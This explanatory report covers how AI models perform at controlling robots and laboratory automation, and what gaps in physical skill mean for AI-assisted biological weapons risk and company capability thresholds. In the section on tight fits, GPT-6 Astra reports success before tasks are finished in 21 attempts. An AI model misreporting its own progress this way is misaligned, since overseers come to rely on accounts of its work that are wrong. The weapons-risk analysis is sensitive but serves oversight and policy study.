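Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, tested twelve models for Anthropic on simulated robots, including a four-legged robot, a humanoid and an arm. They also tried some models on a real four-legged robot. The study compares four levels of control:

- **Direct control:** the model chooses low-level commands, such as the force in each joint, at every step.
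- **Writing a controller:** the model writes a program that turns sensor readings into commands, and the program runs the robot.
- **Training a controller:** the model sets up the training of a small neural network, which learns to run the robot by trial and error.
- **Directing a pretrained policy:** the model gives instructions to a policy, which in robotics means a program that decides the robot's next movement. Here it is a network that someone else has already trained.

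A model that controls a robot directly has to work out how every joint affects the robot's balance, but with a pretrained walking policy it only has to choose a speed and a direction.

Models are far too slow to control a legged robot directly in real time, which takes about 83 commands a second. The models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so the researchers paused the simulation while the models worked. The results therefore show what faster models might do. Even with the pauses, no model got the humanoid to stand up from the floor.

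The models did better when they wrote programs. Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview wrote controllers that kept the four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show stable balance. When the models could steer the same robot through a walking policy, Mythos Preview, generally the strongest model in the study, scored 54 out of 100 across eleven navigation tasks.

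### Pointing at the object

The arm had to do simple kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove. This version of direct control was easier than setting joint forces, because the model only had to specify how the gripper should move. After each movement, the model received pictures and readings from the gripper's force sensors, but not the coordinates of the objects.

Models completed between 0 and 5.5% of these tasks. Each model made 200 attempts, and the best, Mythos Preview, succeeded 11 times. Newer models often got part of the way and were more likely than older ones to reach and grasp the right object.

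A simple pointing tool greatly improved the models' performance. It put a small red X on the image from the gripper's camera. The model could move the X and use the tool to identify the object under it and get its distance. On a smaller set of ten tasks, Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% (3 of 50 attempts) to 32% (16 of 50). The other models also gained a lot.

Two other aids gave the models similar information but barely helped. One coloured the picture by distance, and the other marked and labelled each object. Berman and colleagues suggest that the useful information was too spread out. The pointing tool gave the models one fact at a time in words and numbers, which models usually handle better than pictures.

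The same was true of the walking robots. A compass that gave the robot's heading in degrees helped every model tested, and overall it helped more than any of the camera aids. This fits the earlier evidence that models lose track of which way they are facing.

The researchers also replaced the pictures with detailed descriptions written by Google's Gemini 3.1. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, so difficulty reading the pictures had been limiting their performance. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did slightly worse, and Gemini's own performance fell more. The newer models apparently used information in the pictures that the descriptions left out.

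The pointing tool still helped the newer models a lot, probably because they could recognise a plate but couldn't judge exactly where it was. On a real robot, the tool would need a depth sensor and software to recognise objects, both of which make mistakes, so the gain might be smaller.

### Lost in the office

Berman and colleagues asked models to steer the real four-legged robot around one loop of an office corridor using vision alone. Every model failed, whatever software and aids the researchers gave it. Some walked the robot past the opening to the next corridor. Others concluded that the robot was well inside a corridor it hadn't entered, or turned it too far and sent it back the way it had come.

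These were mostly failures to keep track of where the robot was. A walking policy can keep a robot upright, but it doesn't show the model which corridor the robot is in. The researchers ran these tests informally and give no counts, but the simulations showed a similar weakness. In one task, models had to plan a whole route from a map before the robot moved. Mythos Preview did well on a short L-shaped hallway after one practice run. On a longer course, neither it nor Opus 4.7 ever succeeded, even after twenty practice runs.

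An aid can also mislead a model. The researchers drew a crosshair at the centre of the robot's view that showed where the robot was heading but not how wide it was. Opus 4.6 used the crosshair to correct its course down a hallway. But when it saw a small trash can to the left of the crosshair, it concluded that the can was out of the way. The can was directly in front of the robot, which got a leg caught in it and dragged it for a couple of metres.

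### When supervision makes things worse

Berman and colleagues then gave the models MolmoAct, a vision-language-action policy, which is the same kind of trained network that moved the robot arms in the furniture simulations. MolmoAct proposed each arm movement, and the model could accept, change or replace it.

Every model did far better with MolmoAct's help than under direct control. But on the 40 familiar tasks, every model did worse supervising MolmoAct than MolmoAct did alone.

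The policy supplied most of the skill, and the models hindered it. Mythos Preview hindered it more than Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 did, because it too often replaced the policy's movements when they would have worked.

Whether a supervisor helps depends on how good the policy already is. Suppose the policy alone succeeds on a share *P* of attempts. The supervisor spoils a share *d* of those successes and rescues a share *r* of the failures. Together they succeed at this rate:

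combined success = *P*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *P*)*r*

If the policy succeeds 90% of the time, a supervisor that spoils 10% of the successes and rescues 50% of the failures lowers the success rate to 86%. To raise the rate above 90%, it would have to rescue failures at more than nine times the rate at which it spoils successes. If the policy always fails, the supervisor has no successes to spoil, so any rescue raises the rate.

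The researchers tested this second case with three new tasks that MolmoAct couldn't do at all. This time several models did better than MolmoAct alone, but only Mythos Preview solved a substantial share of the tasks. Each model had only 36 attempts, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

### Better results by the autumn

The supervision penalty had disappeared in at least one test by October 2026. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated two-armed robot in 510 attempts at 26 household, shop and industrial tasks.

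| Who controlled the robot | Success rate |
|---|---|
| First policy alone | 41.4% |
| Second policy alone | 49.2% |
| Astra alone | 46.7% |
| Astra with the first policy | 53.0% |
| Astra with the second policy | 56.0% |

Astra alone beat six of the eight trained policies in the comparison. Those policies had learned from 6,600 demonstrations of the same tasks, while Astra had notes and pictures from one demonstration of each task.

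Astra is newer than the models in Anthropic's study, but that may not be the only reason it was a better supervisor. These policies were also easier to improve on. When a policy succeeds 41.4% of the time, a supervisor raises the success rate if it rescues failures at just over 0.7 times the rate at which it spoils successes. Astra also supervised less closely, since it could hand over control for up to ten seconds at a time, whereas the models in Anthropic's study reviewed every movement.

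Astra's 46.7% isn't directly comparable with the 5.5% from July, because the robots and tasks were different. But other studies also suggest that direct control is improving quickly. *VIA* (Hu, Gao et al., 2026) gave models a virtual gripper drawn over a picture of the scene, which they could move, check and adjust before the robot arm moved. In ten attempts at each of six simulated tabletop tasks, GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded 38% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 73% and GPT-6 Astra 100%.

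The software around the model can also matter a lot. *JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) raised Astra's score on a set of two-armed robot tasks from 29.7 to 50.3 out of 100 without retraining it. The software kept every picture from earlier in the attempt and stopped each movement after about 0.8 seconds so that Astra could look again. It also estimated distances from ordinary camera images and let Astra run code to calculate positions.

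The distance estimates were often wrong by tens of centimetres, but adding them cut the number of times the gripper closed on nothing from 41 to 16 over 42 attempts. Distance maps had made little difference in Anthropic's study, but Astra may be better at using them. Using the full set of tools was expensive, at $12.53 or more per attempt.

### Tight fits

In Yao and colleagues' study, Astra succeeded on 73.2% of short tasks but only 11.3% of tasks that needed high precision. In every failed attempt to put a peg in a hole or thread a nut, it brought the part to the right place but went wrong at the last step, fitting the parts together.

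Astra received new pictures only after each command had finished, typically about 1.6 seconds later, so it couldn't adjust while the parts were touching. The trained policies reacted faster, but the best scored only 32.5% on the high-precision tasks. Combining Astra with a policy didn't solve the problem, because neither had the skill the other lacked.

In 21 attempts, Astra also stopped and reported success before the whole task was done. In seven of those, it had loaded a dishwasher but not closed it. It had similar trouble telling when a step was complete in the furniture simulations. A model with this problem is a risky supervisor, even if the policy it supervises is good.

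### A puzzle that tools didn't solve

Some failures remain even when tools handle all of the perception and most of the movement. *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* (Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 did on BuilderBench, a set of block-building puzzles in a simulator. The model received the exact position of every block and could use ready-made commands to pick up a block and place it at chosen coordinates.

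In one puzzle, the goal is to build a T shape with two cubes side by side on top of a third. Each cube is 4 centimetres wide, so the centre of each upper cube is 2 centimetres to one side of the lower cube's centre, exactly above the lower cube's edge. The first upper cube can therefore easily fall before the second is in place.

The solution is to turn the bottom cube by 45 degrees. Its corners then reach 2√2, or about 2.8, centimetres from its centre, so the bottom cube supports each upper cube under its centre.

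Opus 4.6 had three rounds to solve the puzzle but never tried turning the bottom cube. It identified the stack as unstable, but kept trying versions of the same plan. Ghugare and colleagues think the main problem is that models immediately try whatever seems most likely to work, instead of experimenting with the blocks to learn something.

This was one of the strongest models in March 2026, but the gap may already have narrowed. Hu and colleagues included a version of the T puzzle among their six tasks, so Astra's perfect score means that it solved the puzzle all ten times. (The puzzle was public by then, so Astra may have learned the answer in training.)

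### Programming a robot dog

A model can also help by programming a robot instead of driving it. In August 2025, eight Anthropic employees who weren't robotics experts tried to get robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. One team of four could use Claude Opus 4.1, and the other team had only the internet. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with Claude took about half as long on the tasks that both teams finished.

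In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the programming tasks in June 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone, except that a researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands. Both human teams had completed four of these tasks: connecting to the robot's camera, connecting to its laser distance sensor, writing a program to drive it, and tracking its position. Opus 4.7 finished all four in 9 minutes 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it.

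This is a large gain in speed, but most of the work was finding the right way to connect to the robot and writing code. Even tracking the robot's position is a problem that existing software can solve. The human comparison also involved only two teams on a single day, and the organisers gave the team without Claude a hint after it got stuck.

Opus 4.7 had more trouble with the ball. It got the robot behind the ball, in position to knock it back, but couldn't control the robot well enough to bring the ball back. The human teams' programs had failed at this too. People did better with a handheld controller, because they could see the ball going off course and correct the next nudge. A researcher with more robotics experience managed to program the robot to fetch the ball, so the hardware was capable of it.

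A later drone test, Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*, isolated the spatial problem more clearly. It divided an indoor task, finding and following a person, into five parts. The standard was software that people had written with AI help. In its best runs, Claude Fable 5 met that standard on four parts. On the fifth, building a 3D model of the office from video, the best result was about 47% of the standard. On the real drone, errors in the 3D model carried over into navigation, and Fable 5 flew the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

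Methods for all five parts already exist. Fable 5 could probably have finished the task if given a good map, so its weakness might matter little to a user who could make one.

### Machines with everything in its place

Laboratory automation helps more than a map does, because the equipment's designers have already decided where everything goes. A liquid-handling robot moves small amounts of liquid between plates, which are trays of tiny wells. The plates sit in fixed positions, and each well has a letter for its row and a number for its column, so "from A1 to B3" describes a move completely. The robot's software has the dimensions of each type of plate and can use them to work out how the arm should move.

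The model still has to name the right plates, calculate the volumes and put the steps in a sensible order, but this is mostly coding and arithmetic, which models do well.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing a program for a liquid-handling robot to join pieces of DNA, a routine laboratory procedure. A grader checked each program in simulation and gave partial credit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100% on all ten runs, while GPT-5.4 averaged 73%.

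Nine human experts, with doctorates in biology or similar experience and at least two years of Python programming, averaged 20%. The researchers suspect that presenting the job as a coding task lowered the experts' scores, and several experts made programming errors. The result therefore doesn't show that models understand laboratory work five times as well as biologists do.

The researchers also tried the procedure on a real robot with an older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high. It succeeded in all three runs, and sequencing confirmed that the DNA was correct.

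This test required some vision, because the model worked from webcam photographs of the robot's layout. But a human assistant told it which wells held which materials and how concentrated the DNA was. When a program failed to load, the assistant copied the error message back to the model, which usually fixed the problem on the next try. The most common mistakes were wrong commands and wrong names, such as an incorrect name for a type of plate. These are easy to catch because the software rejects them, whereas Gemini's impossible drilling plan for the brass rod would have produced no error message.

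### Thousands of recipes for one protein

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used automation on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a standard test protein. Robots in Ginkgo's laboratory made the mixtures and measured the results, and GPT-5 used the data to design the next batch. After six rounds, the best mixture made the protein for 40% less than the previous record.

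GPT-5 produced a file listing the contents of each well on a 384-well plate. It didn't have to look at the laboratory or control a robot arm. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that software checked that the machines could carry out each design, then turned it into instructions. Ginkgo's staff had written all the programs that ran the machines.

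Only two of 480 plates had serious design flaws. (The paper also gives a total of more than 580 plates, the figure OpenAI uses.) But GPT-5 had to produce twice as many designs as the researchers needed, because some failed the software checks. The low error rate is therefore the result of both the model and the checking software.

Such checks can miss design errors, as one of the two flawed plates shows. GPT-5 made a mistake in converting units, so each well contained only two ingredients and produced no protein. The software accepted the design because the robots could carry it out.

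GPT-5 also wasn't responsible for the whole saving. One of the largest improvements came when the researchers gave it internet access and the paper describing the previous record. Around the same time, Ginkgo's staff improved two of the main ingredients.

### What people still did

People did much of the physical work in both laboratory projects. In Ginkgo's laboratory, they prepared the materials and loaded and unloaded the machines. The record-low cost came from tests in small tubes, which people ran by hand, according to the paper. For the DNA experiments, someone had to set up the robot and tell the model what was in the wells.

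People also dealt with unexpected faults. Early in the protein project, samples that should have been identical gave very different results. GPT-5's written analysis included the problem, but the model had only the data to work from. Ginkgo's staff tested the liquids by hand and changed several of them, because some were forming solids or were hard for the machines to dispense accurately. Typical variation within a plate then fell from more than 40% in some early results to 17%.

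Using a robot still requires spatial and physical reasoning when something goes wrong. A program that moves liquid from well A1 to well B3 works only if the plate is where the software expects it to be and the liquid flows normally. If someone loads the plate the wrong way round, the robot can make every move correctly and still ruin the experiment. A model could help by noticing the mistake in a photograph, but one with weak spatial reasoning might miss it.

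Maintenance is a similar problem, since someone has to clean the machines, replace worn parts and check that they still measure accurately. Neither laboratory project tested whether a model could do this or guide a beginner through it.

People also have to stop a machine when the instructions are wrong. During the first Project Fetch, the team with Claude told its robot dog to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. The robot headed straight for the table, and the organiser had to grab it and switch it off.

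How skilled these people need to be probably depends on the equipment. OpenAI reports that the protein project needed experienced operators for the practical details. The assistant in the DNA experiments mostly took photographs and passed on error messages, which a beginner could do, but the procedure was routine and someone had already set up the small robot.

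## What does the gap say about weapons risk?

The gap is somewhat reassuring about lone novices, who would have to do unfamiliar physical work with little more than a chatbot's help. It is much less reassuring about experts, organised groups and states, because they already have people who can see what instructions mean and carry them out. Even when a model helps a novice only with planning, it can make a small chance of success several times larger.

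The case for reassurance is largely historical. Some scholars of weapons programmes have long argued that a lack of people with the right experience slowed these programmes more than a lack of information did.

### What documents couldn't pass on

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made this argument about nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). The United States built its first bomb in about three years, without knowing that it would work. The countries that followed knew a bomb was possible but took longer. The Soviet Union needed about four years, despite having detailed information from spies. Britain took more than five years from its decision in 1947 to its first test in 1952, although British scientists had worked on the American project.

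Countries that built nuclear weapons later were no faster than the first, which suggests that written knowledge wasn't enough. They also had less money and industry, so missing skill can't explain all of the delay. American weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that their work depended on judgment, which newcomers learned over years alongside experienced colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons, even if the documents survived.

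Documents have taken people further when the task was only to design a weapon. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. After about three years, they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. The laboratory didn't ask them to build it, so the experiment, like a written test, didn't show whether they could.

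Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made a similar case for biological weapons in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which covers several state programmes and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Expertise tended to stay with the people and teams that had developed it. Programmes did better when those teams stayed together and shared what they learned, which secrecy made harder. Aum Shinrikyo had money and members with science degrees, but its attempts at biological weapons failed.

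These histories support the idea that know-how is a barrier, but only part of that know-how is spatial. A designer's sense of which result to trust, or a team's habit of discussing failures, has little to do with picturing how parts fit together. Some of the know-how is also relational tacit knowledge, which a chatbot may be able to pass on. So AI could lower the barrier without getting better at spatial reasoning.

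The barrier also didn't stop everyone. Britain and the Soviet Union got their bombs a few years later than they might have.

### Buying the skill instead

The usual reply is that people now need less skill, because they can buy a machine or pay someone else to do the work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes BioMARS, a system in which AI models write laboratory instructions, check for mistakes and direct a two-armed robot. It grew cells by itself, which many novices in the Active Site trial never managed, and its results were comparable to those of people working by hand. Commercial providers also sell specialised work that once required a dedicated facility.

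This reply is a strong prediction but a weaker description of the present. Chan and colleagues take automation seriously but still conclude that tacit knowledge and physical execution are substantial barriers. Ginkgo's automated laboratory still needed experienced staff, and a novice who bought the same machines would need them too.

Buying a service also exposes someone with harmful aims to screening that they would avoid by doing the work themselves. The company can ask who the customer is, check the order and refuse it. Automation therefore helps most if the buyer has money, staff and a believable reason for wanting the work done. A state or a well-funded organisation fits that description much better than a lone novice does.

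### The weak stage caps the total but not the increase

According to the bottleneck argument, better planning adds little risk if people still can't do the physical work. Simple arithmetic shows where the argument is right and wrong.

Suppose that a harmful project has two stages, planning and execution. Someone has a 20% chance of getting the plan right and a 5% chance of carrying it out. If the stages are independent, the overall chance of success is:

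0.20 × 0.05 = 1%

Now suppose that an AI model raises the chance of a good plan to 80% but does nothing for execution:

0.80 × 0.05 = 4%

The total can't go above 5%, however good the plan is, so execution is a bottleneck. But the risk has still quadrupled, and it would have quadrupled whatever the chance of execution was, because that chance is a factor in both totals and cancels out when you compare them. If the chance of execution had been 60%, the total would have gone from 12% to 48%, which is also a fourfold increase.

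The weak stage limits the absolute increase, which is 3 percentage points in the first case and 36 in the second. A fourfold increase in a negligible risk may still be negligible, but going from 1% to 4% is serious when the harm is enormous. If better plans also persuaded twice as many people to try, the expected number of successes would be eight times as high.

A fourfold gain on paper isn't far-fetched. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. (Accuracy on such tasks isn't the chance that a whole plan works, so the close match with the example is a coincidence.)

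Improvements in the two stages also multiply each other. If planning is at 20%, doubling execution from 5% to 10% adds 1 percentage point to the total. If AI has raised planning to 80%, the same improvement adds 4 points. So, assuming that spatial reasoning is what holds execution back, a model that became better at guiding physical work would add more risk now than it would have when models were bad at planning.

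### When the stages aren't independent

In reality, the same person's chances at the two stages are probably related. Imagine 100 people, of whom 20 can plan and 5 can do the physical work. AI then enables 60 more of them to plan. The result depends on which people have the physical skill:

| Who can do the physical work | Succeed without AI | Succeed with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Five people spread evenly across the group | 1 | 4 |
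| Five people who could already plan | 5 | 5 |
| Five people who couldn't plan, all of whom AI helps | 0 | 5 |

In the second case, AI adds nothing, because everyone it helps gets stuck on the lab work. In the third, every success is due to AI.

The truth is probably between the first two cases, since laboratory training tends to teach people both to plan an experiment and to carry it out. If three of the five skilled people could already plan, three would succeed without AI. The other two would be among the 80 people who couldn't plan. AI helps 60 of those 80, so on average it would help 1.5 of the two. The total would rise from 3 to 4.5, an increase of 50% instead of 300%.

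But some people do fit the third case. Skilled technicians may lack the theory, and scientists may have laboratory skills but not know a neighbouring field. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI can serve as a bridge for experts in adjacent fields.

The plan can also affect how hard the execution is. A good plan may avoid difficult work, and a good adviser may explain a failure. If AI raised the chance of successful planning to 80%, and this doubled the chance of successful execution, the overall chance of success would be 8%, above the supposed cap of 5%. A bad plan has the opposite effect. In the Active Site trial, for example, no amount of manual skill could have made the wrong DNA sequences work.

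The cap also applies only to a single attempt. Someone with an independent 5% chance on each try would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40). Real attempts aren't independent, because a person who lacks a basic skill may fail ten times for the same reason, or may learn from each failure. Each try also takes time and money and gives other people another chance to notice. Still, a trial that ends after eight weeks may underestimate what a patient person could do.

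### Who already has the skill?

Chan and colleagues recommend that evaluators report uplift separately for different kinds of user. The table below shows why, using made-up numbers. The real chances are surely much lower for anyone but a state. In each row, AI improves planning but not execution.

| Actor | Planning | Execution | Overall chance | Relative increase | Absolute increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
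| Lone novice | 20% → 80% | 5% | 1% → 4% | 4 times | 3 points |
| Lone expert | 80% → 90% | 40% | 32% → 36% | 1.13 times | 4 points |
| Organised group | 60% → 90% | 40% | 24% → 36% | 1.5 times | 12 points |
| State | 90% → 95% | 80% | 72% → 76% | 1.06 times | 4 points |

The lone novice has by far the largest relative gain but the smallest absolute gain. Novices have the most to learn but are the least able to apply what they learn. Chan and colleagues likewise expect lone actors to gain mainly information and troubleshooting help, but to remain limited by their lack of expertise and physical skill.

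In an organised group, one member can use the model while another with laboratory experience looks at what is on the bench. The group therefore doesn't need a model with good spatial reasoning, as long as its members can describe to each other what they see. Ouagrham-Gormley's history gives reason to doubt that this always works, because a secretive group may be bad at sharing knowledge.

States already have specialists and laboratories, so AI should increase their chances by a smaller factor. But Chan and colleagues point out that even a modest improvement could matter a lot when a state combines it with its own data, staff and automated equipment. A state could also afford to build tools to make up for a model's spatial weakness.

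Insiders, such as people who work with dangerous materials in a laboratory, are experts who also have access, and they may be able to get round the checks that would stop an outsider. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks. Better spatial reasoning in a chatbot would have made little difference to someone like that.

### Experts or novices?

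Some people who work on biosecurity think evaluators should worry more about experts than about novices. Experts ask better questions and catch more of a model's mistakes, so they should benefit from each new model first. By the time a trial shows that novices can finish a hard task with AI, experts may have been getting dangerous help for a year or more. Past attackers also tended to have scientific training, as the anthrax case and Aum Shinrikyo suggest.

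There is some recent evidence for the concern about experts. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. That wording doesn't establish that the scientists meant to make a weapon, but it suggests that the company is worried about some trained users.

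The counterargument is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose there are 1,000 novices for every expert, and people in both groups are equally likely to want to cause mass deaths. In the table, AI adds 3 percentage points to each novice's chance and 4 to each expert's. AI would then add 750 times as much risk through novices as through experts.

That conclusion depends almost entirely on the 5% chance of execution. The added risk from experts would be larger only if a novice's chance were below about 1 in 15,000. A novice's chance could be that low if the work has several hard stages. For example, someone with a 4% chance at each of three independent physical stages has a 1 in 15,625 chance of completing all three.

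People disagree about whether experts or novices pose the greater risk partly because they disagree about how hard the physical work is. Someone who thinks a determined novice has a few chances in a hundred of succeeding should worry mostly about novices, but if the chance is closer to one in a hundred thousand, experts are the main concern. About 6% of participants in the Active Site trial completed the core tasks, but this can't settle the disagreement because the trial was easier than a real project in some ways.

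People with some university training may deserve more attention than complete novices or specialists. They are much more common than specialists, and Chan and colleagues think they may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. They may also have enough laboratory experience to make up for some of a model's spatial mistakes.

### What the companies have decided

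AI companies set capability thresholds and decide whether each model has reached them. They don't publish an estimate of the chance that someone succeeds in making a weapon. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon", according to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's release report on the model's abilities and risks. A model reaches CB-2 if it could do the job of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

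Anthropic has concluded that several recent models have reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In June 2026 it called the CB-2 judgment "much less clear" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and said that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5, explaining that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. In November, the company decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached CB-2 either.

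The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the November decision but criticises how Anthropic reached it. The company doesn't make clear what result would have put a model over the threshold, and Mowshowitz doubts that its method would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. The essay *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes warning levels between the two thresholds, based on which bottlenecks a model has reduced. These levels would suit the problem of physical skill well, because a model that became good at guiding someone's hands could trigger a warning before anyone had to decide whether it equalled a world-class expert.

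Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an update to the threshold for novel weapons. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on the policy-tracking website ConductAtlas, the older wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the newer wording requires a model to be able to replace world-leading specialists from start to finish. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the newer wording sounds harder to meet. A model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers might well have met the older one.

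OpenAI's two levels are similar. A model is "High" if it can give novices meaningful help to create known severe threats. It is "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra as High but not Critical.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes a level at which a model helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. That definition distinguishes attackers by their resources, which could include skilled helpers, and doesn't mention physical or spatial skill.

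### Do these decisions rely on physical limits?

OpenAI comes closest to relying on them. It says that one of the main obstacles for novices is probably learning to work in a wet lab, "especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting". But it doesn't call Astra safe on that basis. Written tests of laboratory knowledge were enough for OpenAI to rate the model High as a precaution, and it says studies of people in real laboratories might later change that rating. Its discussion of biological and chemical capabilities doesn't mention spatial reasoning.

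OpenAI names creative ideas and biological design as the obstacles to its Critical level. It tests for the level by having models make predictions about biological data, which they can do entirely on a computer. But the level seems like it should depend on physical ability, since a model can't complete a whole engineering cycle without someone or something to do the physical work.

Anthropic's reasons for keeping Mythos 5.2 below CB-2 are also mostly about thinking. In the system card passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic says the model makes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how new an idea is. Graders gave even the best plan produced with the model's help no more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. That low score could partly reflect physical problems with the plan, but the quoted passages don't mention spatial reasoning.

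This makes sense for CB-2, because experts can supply their own spatial and manual skill. The gap matters more for CB-1, which is about people with only basic training. But Anthropic already treats its strongest models as having reached CB-1, and OpenAI treats Astra as having reached its own equivalent. Neither company is assuming that weak spatial reasoning makes these models safe, so if it did turn out to stop novices, that would be a reason to think the companies had been too cautious.

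It would also be risky to start assuming now that models are bad at physical guidance. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports better vision and "substantial progress on robotics evaluations", only two months after the previous version. A company that lowered its safeguards because of this weakness would have to check for it again with every release.

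## Do text-based evaluations overstate or understate AI's help?

When an AI company decides how strictly to safeguard a new model, much of its evidence comes from tests that people and models take on a screen. These tests probably overstate how much a model would help a novice with physical work. Some may understate how much it would help specialists and well-equipped laboratories, though the evidence for that is thinner. The tests reveal very little about spatial reasoning, even when they include pictures.

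### What a virology question measures

The best known of these tests is the Virology Capabilities Test, on which o3 beat 94% of experts. According to SecureBio, which developed it, the test has 322 questions about practical work in virology laboratories, with a focus on why experiments go wrong. The questions draw on textbook, tacit and visual knowledge but leave out openly hazardous material.

Each question comes with a list of statements, and the model has to select every correct one. It gets no credit if it misses one or adds a wrong one. The experts who set the human standard averaged about 22%, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and permission to use anything except AI models and colleagues.

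The marking makes the experts look worse than they were, because they had to judge every statement in a list correctly to score. The lists have between four and ten statements. With seven independent judgments, a person who is right about 80% of the statements would score about 21% (0.80^7), and someone who is right about 92% would score about 56%.

Leading models now score in the fifties. SecureBio scored a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 at 52.0% in April 2026, higher than any expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* put that model at about 54% in June, and Anthropic reported 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. By the seven-statement arithmetic, these models make fewer than half as many mistakes as the experts, which is impressive but less dramatic than a score two and a half times as high.

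Differences of a few points between models mean little. When Anthropic updated the software it uses to run the test, Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, reversing their order.

### Does the model need the picture?

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of the test with 279 questions, 172 of which require images. Beam's developers tested the model only on the other 107. Experts scored 21.1% on those text-only questions, close to their average on the full test, so the image questions don't seem to have been much harder for them.

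A benchmark could call a question "multimodal" because it includes a picture, even if it doesn't test spatial reasoning. Suppose the picture is a photograph of a wardrobe whose door won't close. If the text mentions that the door catches at the top corner, the model may not need the photograph. Asking for the part number on the hinge tests reading, and asking what kind of hinge it is tests object recognition. The model has to work out how the hinge sits in the photograph only if the question is something like which screw to turn, and in which direction, to move the door to the left.

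The simplest check is to run the same questions again without the pictures. If a model scores 58% with them and 50% without, the pictures add only 8 points, and the model can get most of its score from the text alone. Testers can also swap in an unrelated picture to see whether the model responds differently.

Two further versions help show how the model uses the picture. One replaces it with a written description, as in the tests with IKEA manuals, to separate what the model knows from how well it reads pictures. The description mustn't give away the answer, which is hard to avoid because its writer may do the spatial reasoning without meaning to. The other mirrors or rotates the picture in cases where that changes the correct answer. A model that gives the same answer as before isn't using the arrangement of things in the picture.

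SecureBio reports a separate score for the text-only questions, but that score can't replace these checks. The text-only questions are different from the ones with images, so they might be easier or harder for reasons unrelated to images.

### Novices with models, and models without novices

Testing a model alone doesn't measure how well people perform with its help. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices tasks from eight sets of difficult biology problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Some participants could use only the internet, while others also had several leading models from mid-2025, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

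Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Chan and colleagues cite this result as a fourfold gain. But Zhang and colleagues label the interval as an odds ratio, so accuracy itself rose by a little less. Novices without models got about 5% right, or one correct answer for every 19 wrong ones. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, which is roughly three and a half times the original but still far from mastery.

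On the virology test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, which put them above the expert average of 22.2%. The novices had up to an hour and a half per question, at least three times as long as the experts, so some of their lead may come from the extra time.

Only ten of the study's 57 participants did all the written tests, switching between working with models and without them. Most of the ten had studied subjects such as English, psychology or film. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program in Python, and typically each did a single coding task. The result is good evidence of a large gain on these tasks, but ten people are too few to represent novices in general.

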